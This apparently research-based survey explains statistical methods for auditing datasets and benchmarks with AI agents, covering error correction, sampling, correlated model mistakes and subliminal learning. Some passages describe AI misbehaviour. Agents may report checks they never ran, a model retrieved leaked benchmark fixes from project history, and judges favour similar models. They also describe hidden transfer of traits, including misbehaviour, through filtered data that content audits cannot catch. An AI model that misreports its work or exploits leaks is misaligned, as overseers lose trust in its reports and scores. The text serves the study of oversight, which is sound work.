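Let θ be the share of records that are faulty, *R* the agent's recall and *F* its false-positive rate. The agent flags a share *R* of the faulty records and a share *F* of the sound ones, so its overall flag rate is

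*p* = *R*θ + *F*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected fault rate:

θ = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

In the example, this is (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to language models used as judges. Before anyone has checked a flag, the correction can estimate how many records are faulty, but it can't identify the ones the agent missed. Once a person has checked every flag, they can estimate the total without the false-positive rate by dividing the confirmed faults by the recall, which gives 400 / 0.8 = 500.

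Either way, the answer is only as good as the figure for recall. With the same 780 flags and a false-positive rate of 4 percent, the formula gives:

| Assumed recall | Estimated fault rate | Estimated faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4% | 44 |
| 80% | 5.0% | 100 |
| 70% | 5.8% | 173 |
| 60% | 6.8% | 271 |
| 50% | 8.3% | 413 |

A developer who believes that recall is 90 percent when it is 60 percent would expect 44 missed faults instead of 271. The estimated fault rate is even more sensitive to the false-positive rate. Assuming a false-positive rate of 3 percent instead of 4 raises the estimate to 6.2 percent, and assuming 5 percent lowers it to 3.7 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false positives dominate the error when the thing being counted is rare, because even a small share of a very large group of sound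 items produces many false flags.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1 percent of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2 percent of the others. At those rates, the correction reduces a raw figure of 5 percent to about 2 percent but leaves one of 20 percent almost unchanged.

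The formula can also fail. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimated fault rate is negative if the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and had a recall of only about 20 percent, measured by type of fault. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true fault rate unless people have checked independently.

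To estimate recall and the false-positive rate, people have to label some faulty and some sound records, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes the estimated fault rate less certain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If people label 100 faulty and 100 sound records in the example, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the fault rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels. Dividing the same 200 labels into 20 faulty and 180 sound records reduces the margin to about 3.8 points, because the false-positive rate matters more here.

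### Sampling the records that the agent passed

A more direct method is for people to check a random sample of the 9,220 records that the agent didn't flag. If a share *u* of the unflagged records is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find no faults is (1 − *u*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *u* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find no faults, people can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate among the unflagged records is below about 3/*n*.

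After 300 clean checks, the upper limit on remaining faults is 1 percent, or 92 of the 9,220 records. With 400 confirmed faults, the agent's recall would then be at least 81 percent. To show that no more than 10 faults remain, people would need almost 2,800 clean checks.

But in the example, people who checked 300 records would probably find some faults. About 1.1 percent of the unflagged records are faulty, so a sample of 300 would contain about three faults on average, and none only about 4 percent of the time. A sample with none would give an upper limit of 92 missed faults when the true number is 100, an error that a 95 percent confidence level allows. If people found exactly three faults, the best estimate would be 92 missed faults, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 20 to 270. The agent's recall could then be anywhere from 60 to 95 percent. So 300 checks are enough to show that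 the dataset isn't clean and to rule out the case with 600 missed faults, but not to measure recall precisely.

The limit of 3/*n* hardly depends on the size of the dataset. For the 15-million-document sample of FineWeb, 300 clean checks would also give a limit of 1 percent, but there could still be as many as 150,000 bad documents. For the 445 SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's filter had passed, 60 clean checks would have given a limit of 5 percent, or about 22 broken tasks.

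These figures assume that people recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 70 percent of faults, 300 checks that find no fault put the upper limit on the fault rate at 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. False alarms raise the reported fault rate. If about 1 percent of the unflagged records are faulty and people wrongly reject 1 percent of the sound ones, they will report a fault rate of about 2 percent.

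### Sampling by stated confidence

An agent may also report how sure it is about each item, which people can use to decide what to check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for a related problem, estimating what share of a model's answers are correct. The same mathematics applies to estimating what share of records are sound.

The researchers used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Each model gave an answer and rated the probability that the answer was right from 1 to 100. Both tests have an answer key, so the researchers could simulate an audit by revealing the correct result for only a few answers and comparing the estimated score with the true score.

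They sorted a model's answers into bands by stated confidence, drew a random sample from each band, and weighted each band's accuracy by its size. If band *j* contains a share *w*ⱼ of all answers and a share *a*ⱼ of its sampled answers are correct, the estimated accuracy is

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

The models' confidence was often far too high. On MMMU-Pro, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 percentage points. This overconfidence doesn't bias the estimate, because confidence only determines which band an answer goes into. But if a person checked only the low-confidence answers, the estimate would be biased, because they would miss the high-confidence mistakes.

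The way people divide their checks among the confidence bands greatly affects the error of the estimate. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 checks split equally among the bands, the typical error in estimating that figure was 4.56 percentage points. When larger bands got proportionally more checks, it was 2.46 points. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the proportional split helped only a little. The equal split was worse than ignoring confidence because most answers were in one or two bands and it put too many checks in the others.

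Choi and colleagues also give a cautious rule for the number of checks, which holds however the errors are spread among the bands. With proportional sampling, 738 checks guarantee an estimate within 5 points of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. In their simulations, about 200 were usually enough.

### When a verifier saves human labels

Choi and colleagues then tested whether a second model, called a verifier, could reduce the number of human labels. The verifier accepts or rejects each answer. They define its discrimination gap as the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the worked example, the agent passes 96 percent of the sound records and 20 percent of the faulty ones, so its gap is 0.76. The gap is also *R* − *F*, the denominator in the correction formula, so when it is small, any error in the measured rates has a large effect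 on the corrected result.

A verifier can be highly accurate and still have almost no gap. The agent in the example classifies 9,520 of the 10,000 records correctly, or 95.2 percent. A program that never flagged anything would classify 9,500 correctly, or 95 percent. Its gap would be zero, so the correction formula would divide by zero.

To see whether a verifier saves work, Choi and colleagues compare two ways of reaching the same precision. People can either label a random sample and use it directly, or label items to measure the verifier's error rates and then correct its verdicts. In the notation of the worked example, the number of labels needed for the first method divided by the number needed for the second is

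*E* = θ(1 − θ)(*R* − *F*)² / [θ√(*R*(1 − *R*)) + (1 − θ)√(*F*(1 − *F*))]².

The verifier saves labels only if *E* is greater than 1, and for the agent in the example, *E* is about 0.65. Measuring the agent's error rates would therefore take about 55 percent more human labels than estimating the fault rate from a random sample without the agent. The agent is still useful for finding the 400 faults, but this is a poor way to use it to count them.

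Eight models each verified the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs per test. On MMLU-Pro, *E* was above 1 for only 6 pairs. The best pair was GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with 89 percent accuracy and an *E* of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost as accurate when it checked GPT-5.5, at 84 percent, but its *E* was only 0.25, so using it would have required four times as many human labels as a random sample. GPT-5.5 was right so often that a verifier could have reached about 81 percent accuracy by accepting every answer.

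No pair on MMMU-Pro had an *E* above 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of the correct answers there, but also 40.2 percent of the wrong ones.

Even the six successful pairs save money only if human labels cost enough to justify paying for the verifier. The break-even price per human label was about $0.09 for the best pair and about $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 for the others. For the remaining 50 pairs, the verifier would not be worthwhile at any price of human labour by this calculation. A lawyer's review of a dataset, at $207 in the test of LG AI Research's licence-tracing agent, costs far more than any of these thresholds. But the thresholds would be higher for such an agent, because the break-even price rises in proportion to the cost of each verdict, and investigating a dataset costs much more than checking one multiple-choice answer.

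The comparison somewhat favors the verifiers. It assumes that people already know which answers are right and wrong when they choose what to label, so it leaves out the work of finding enough of each kind. If 5 percent of records are faulty, people have to read about 20 random records to find one faulty one. However, the verifiers were judges that didn't run code or look anything up. The gap might be much larger for an agent that can run tests, but Choi and colleagues didn't test one.

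Lee and colleagues had already found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was good enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Their analysis also shows that a judge that correctly classifies 95 percent of faulty items and 95 percent of sound ones saves human labels only when between about 6 and 94 percent of items are faulty, and many datasets have a smaller share of faults than that.

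### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

The correction formula uses the human labels only to measure the agent's error rates. A random sample of labelled records also provides a direct estimate of the fault rate, which the formula does not use. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general statistical method of the same name that uses this estimate too.

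People label a random sample of all the records, both flagged and unflagged, and the agent judges every record. Let *y* be the share of faulty records in the sample, *f* the share of the sample that the agent flagged, and *p* the share of the whole dataset that it flagged. The estimated fault rate is

*y* + λ(*p* − *f*).

The original method sets λ to 1. Suppose people check 500 random records from the example and find 30 faulty ones, or 6 percent. The agent had flagged 46 of the 500, or 9.2 percent, but only 7.8 percent of the whole dataset. The sample therefore has a larger share of flagged records than the dataset, and probably a larger share of faulty ones too. With λ at 1, the method subtracts the full difference of 1.4 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 6 to 4.6 percent.

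Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems outside AI. To show that more than 20 percent of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels when they also used a model's predictions and 449 when they didn't. To show that part of the Amazon had been deforested, they needed 21 instead of 35. In all of their applications, treating the predictions as true produced intervals that missed the correct value.

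The method helps only if the agent's verdicts are good enough. The agent in the example makes 480 mistakes, almost as many as there are faults. With λ = 1 and 500 labelled records, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, no better than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, so that the estimate relies less on poor predictions. Here the best value is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 5.3 percent for the sample above and reduces the margin to about 1.5 points. People would need about 38 percent fewer labels to reach that margin than without the agent. The same agent looked useless for counting faults under the correction formula, so the choice of method matters as much as the agent's quality.

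The savings are less certain when there are few labels, because λ is then a rough estimate. Choi and colleagues cite two studies that found this problem.

### What has to hold, and when to check again

These methods require random samples. If people label only the flagged records, or the ones that look interesting, the results no longer apply to the whole dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require that the predictions be independent of the labelled data. A team that rewrites its agent's instructions until they work well on 500 labelled records therefore needs new labelled records to measure the agent's performance.

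The human labels must also be reliable, and they can't be if the agent's suggestions influenced them. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for human mistakes when people's error rates are known, using the same formula as for the agent's mistakes. When those rates are unknown, one label per item isn't enough to determine the true fault rate, however many items people label. Having several people label the same items, or having an expert settle disagreements, can help but takes more work.

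The agent must also behave the same on the records people labelled as on the rest. Developers can easily break this condition when they reuse old measurements. Suppose a new batch has 10 percent faulty records, and the agent's recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. It will flag 11.6 percent of the batch, and the correction formula still gives the right answer:

(0.116 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.10.

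But a developer who assumes that, as last time, about half the flags are right and about 1 percent of the unflagged records are faulty would estimate that only 6.9 percent of all records are faulty. Reusing the old sample for prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give 8.8 percent. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction formula because it stays unbiased when only the share of faults changes.

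The estimate becomes biased if the new data are also harder to judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judges grade answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a gap of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. Applying one set of error rates to both models could even reverse the comparison and give a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The gaps were much closer on mathematics questions, so a developer can't assume that measurements from one kind of data will hold for another.

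A model update can also change the agent's error rates while the data stay the same. Suppose an update lowers the agent's recall from 80 to 60 percent and leaves its false-positive rate at 4 percent. The agent would flag 680 of the original 10,000 records instead of 780. With the old recall, the formula would give a fault rate of 3.7 percent, so the dataset would seem to have improved even though the agent was missing twice as many faults. A sample of 300 unflagged records would contain about six faults on average instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

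Running the new version on records that people have already labelled takes less work and is more informative. With 100 known faulty records, the drop from about 80 detections to about 60 would be obvious, and nobody would have to label anything new. Fiedler notes that practical guides already recommend this when the judge changes. When the data changes, people have to label a fresh random sample, including records that the agent passed, because the old records show only how the agent handles the old kind of data.

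## Errors that agents share, and faults no reader can see

People's labels are expensive, so a developer may want a second agent to check the first one's work. How much the second agent adds depends on whether it misses the same faults. Suppose two agents each miss a share *m* of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is φ. The chance that both miss a given fault is

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

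If two agents each miss 40 percent of the faults and their misses are independent (φ = 0), both miss 16 percent, so together they find 84 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 they find 72 percent, so the second agent adds 12 percentage points instead of 24. If they always miss the same faults, they find 60 percent, the same as one agent alone.

### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The first dataset had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the real pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42 percent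 of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

Using models from two different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In the first dataset, a shared company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. In the second dataset, a shared company raised agreement by about 7 points and a shared base architecture by about 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

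The 60 percent covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of faults that a second auditor would miss. It matters more when two models propose the same correction to a reference answer. Suppose each model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, about 2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. That share rises to about 9 percent if both are wrong on 12 percent of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of those.

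Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that covers both parts of the problem:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

*c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models would give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as chance predicts, and its maximum is 1. If we treat every answer as certain, the second pair of models in the example has *c*<sub>obs</sub> = 0.792 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> = 0.653, so κ is 0.40.

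Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Neither paper tested models as auditors, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that two current models check each other independently.

### Why a pool of models can still find more

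In the BenchGuard test on BIXBench, the five models tended to miss the same issues. Still, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed 11 issues, and the other four together found 7 of them.

They also tended to look for different problems. According to Tu and colleagues, only GPT-5.4 raised flags about grading models that accept just one way of solving a task. Opus raised 20 flags about results that vary randomly from run to run, and the two Gemini models raised none. Many of these flags may be wrong, but a second auditor that looks for different problems is more likely to notice what the first one ignored.

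On ScienceAgentBench, only one of the five models, Opus, caught a reference solution contaminated by test data. The other four missed it even when they could see an agent's attempt at the task. A majority vote would have discarded Opus's finding, and in a pool without Opus, all four auditors would have passed the task.

Adding a different kind of check may catch more faults than adding a different model. In their audit of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues reviewed failed attempts and flagged 39 tasks that an agent had judged sound after reading the task files. Running the same agent several times, as OpenAI did in its own audit, can catch faults that the agent misses by chance, but not those it doesn't recognise as faults.

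### Faults that make scores too high

Many audits start with the tasks that models failed. OpenAI's engineers reviewed the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 couldn't solve consistently, and the ELT-Bench audit covered only columns that had failed grading. This approach can find tests that wrongly reject good work, but it misses tests that wrongly accept bad work, because nobody reviews the passes.

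An invented benchmark of 100 tasks shows how this can affect a score. Ten tasks have tests that nobody can pass, and ten have tests that anything passes. The model solves 64 of the 80 sound tasks, or 80 percent, and passes the ten lenient ones, so its score is 74 percent. Auditors who read every failure but no passes can find the ten impossible tasks but none of the lenient ones. Removing the impossible tasks raises the score to 74 out of 90, or 82 percent, which is more accurate but too high instead of too low.

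The claim that such audits favour faults that lower scores is an inference from how the auditors chose their tasks. None of the audits described so far tested it directly, but some of their results are relevant to it.

The gap between the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro fits the argument. Engineers, who started from the task itself, chose overly weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did. The agents' evidence included earlier attempts and the common ways they had failed. However, both reviews covered tasks picked by the same filter, so the gap could also come from the agents' general tendency not to call a test too weak.

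Better evidence comes from an audit that examined successes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the team behind the coding tool Cursor had an agent read records of attempts at SWE-bench Pro. In 63 percent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the public web. When Cursor's team sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from project histories. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark does not include leaked answers among its four main types of fault.

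The leak affected the score less than the 63 percent suggests. The score fell by 14 points, but it would have fallen by about 55 if the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks without the leak, so it could probably solve most of them. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from the loss of legitimate documentation. Cursor sells coding models that compete with Opus, but its own model's score fell by a similar amount.

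After the corrections to ScienceAgentBench, some scores rose and others fell, which is evidence against the simple claim that automated audits find only faults that lower scores. But BenchGuard compared the parts of each task without starting from failures, so this result is weak evidence about audits that do start from failures. FrontierMath's scores rose after correction, but this isn't good evidence for the claim, because correcting wrong reference answers would raise scores however the auditors found the errors.

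Auditors can reduce the problem by examining a random sample of passes as well as failures. They can also submit deliberately incomplete solutions, or close a suspected leak and rerun the model. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* argues that auditors tend to find leaks in the testing software when they can inspect the software environment and run code over several steps. A model that only reads the instruction and the tests would have no evidence that the project's history contains the answer.

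### Developers that audit with their own models

OpenAI used agents built on its coding product to audit a benchmark used to score its models. Anthropic asked one of its models to review a draft assessment of Anthropic's models. In such cases, the company may have a stake in the result, and the model may favour work that resembles its own.

Earlier studies found that models rated their own output too highly, and Goel and colleagues tested whether models also favor the output of similar models. Nine judge models read 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions and decided, without a reference answer, whether each was correct. All nine tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble an accurate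 judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had outscored the smaller Qwen model by 51 to 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Kim, Garg and colleagues show how shared mistakes produce this pattern when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weaker model gets 40 wrong. Both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge marks the 55 answers that both got right as correct, plus the 9 shared mistakes, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. A model more accurate than the judge scores too low, because it gets no credit for correct answers to questions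 that the judge got wrong. An older auditing model could therefore reject correct training examples written by a newer model, while accepting mistakes from a model closely related to itself.

These experiments cover only the grading of answers, so the size of the effect in data audits is unknown. An agent that runs a program has less room for favouritism than a judge that relies on its prior beliefs.

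OpenAI's interest is harder to assess. Attributing failures to faults in the benchmark makes the company's models look more capable, which helps to sell them. But OpenAI also uses evaluation results in its safety decisions, and a higher score can be a reason for stricter controls. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agent path called fewer tasks broken than the outside engineers did, whereas agents biased toward OpenAI's models would be expected to call more tasks broken. OpenAI had also reported that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, a fault that makes models look better than they are.

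Outsiders can check such conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that were too narrow. This estimate is lower than OpenAI's figure of about 30 percent, but it leaves out tests that are too weak. Outside auditors can have interests too, as Datacurve does in its comparison with its own benchmark. If a developer publishes the evidence for each flag, including any failing program, a competitor can rerun it without trusting the developer or its model.

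### Checks that an agent reports but never ran

An agent may report that it ran a test when it did not. The audits described so far do not measure how often this happens. Such false reports would matter a great deal, because a supervisor who believes that a program has settled a question has little reason to look further.

BenchGuard offers partial protection, because a reviewer can look up the lines that a flag cites and dismiss the flag if it is invented. Its instructions also allow the model to give its highest confidence rating only if a specific line contradicts a specific statement in the task. They tell the model to report a "warning" instead of a "bug" if it can't show that the fault would harm a score.

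An agent that passes an item has no fault to cite, so reviewers need other evidence that it did the checks. The software that runs the agent should keep a log of every command and result, which the agent can't edit. Reviewers can then check a claim that all the tests ran by comparing the agent's report with the log and rerunning a sample of the checks. They can also include a few tasks whose tests are known to crash. An agent that reports a successful run on one of those has either invented the result or misread it.

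### Subliminal learning

In most of the cases so far, an auditor could in principle find the fault by examining the right item. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues, first released in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, suggests that some harmful data contain no single item that would reveal the fault.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the output and used what remained to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the owl instruction. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data. When the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. They called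 this subliminal learning. Teachers trained to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues then tried ordinary sentences. A teacher model that favored one animal paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a software update. One language model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second language model rejected only about 2 percent of the paraphrases the first had accepted. Students trained on the paraphrases of a teacher that favored dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 points for the other three animals, including owls, for which it was not statistically significant.

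The preference for dolphins transferred almost as strongly (18.1 points) when the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins. No one checked all the paraphrases, so some traces of meaning may have survived the filters. But a reader who approved these paraphrases as accurate and free of praise for dolphins would have been right about nearly all of them.

### Why the shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to a change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,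 where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any inputs, even numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, the same calculation gives no reason for its changes to match the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for number data exchanged between the model families OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student named tigers in 8.4 percent of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, and in 2.6 percent afterward.

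Some transfer can still occur without a shared base, but sharing one makes strong transfer much more likely. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on numbers and compared the students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 points among those students. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest effects between different models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

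Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common technique that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small added update. The effect was strongest when the update was neither very simple nor very complex, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 12.9 percent when it had none. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9 percent.

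Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that subliminal learning is usually absent when developers train all the weights. The effect was stronger with more data and with constraints meant to limit how much a model changes. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer after training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so full training doesn't guarantee that traits won't spread. Most of this research tests whether models pick up a favourite animal, and it doesn't show how often harmful traits spread in commercial training.

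### What an audit of the content can't find

If a trait can pass through accurate paraphrases, an auditor can judge every item correctly and still approve a dataset that changes the model. Replacing the agents with people doesn't help, because they read the same text. Checking a random sample of unflagged items doesn't help either, because the statistical limits on missed faults assume that a reader would recognise a fault on seeing it. An attacker could also try to exploit this weakness.

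Sometimes the signal lies in the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other. In small Pythia models, this kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer. Nobody could point to a faulty number in such a dataset, but comparing it with an unbiased model's output might reveal the unusual frequencies. Checking frequencies would still miss many cases, because the same procedure kept only 5 to 36 percent of the transfer in OLMo models, and in earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

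Records of where data came from are the most practical protection. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. If the record also includes the base model, a developer can see when teacher and student share one and choose a different teacher for sensitive work. Doing so should weaken the transfer of traits through number data, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites evidence that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures.

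Testing the teacher is not fully reliable either. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. Provenance records therefore need to describe the teacher's training data as well as name the teacher.

An auditor with access to the teacher can also run checks that a reader of the text cannot. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier research traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving these positions out of training removed most of the transfer. An auditor needs the models to find those positions, because the text shows only what one teacher wrote.

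Developers can also examine the student after training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a scan that compares the student's probabilities for every word or word fragment with those of students trained on harmless data. The scan detected preferences for particular words almost perfectly in two model families, and developers don't need to know what to look for to use it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify traits from the change in the student's weights, also without the training data.

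The scan of word probabilities did not detect a behavioral trait. To find such a trait, developers would have to test the student's behavior in many situations, including under the instructions used in training, because Nief and colleagues' student showed little of its preference without those instructions.
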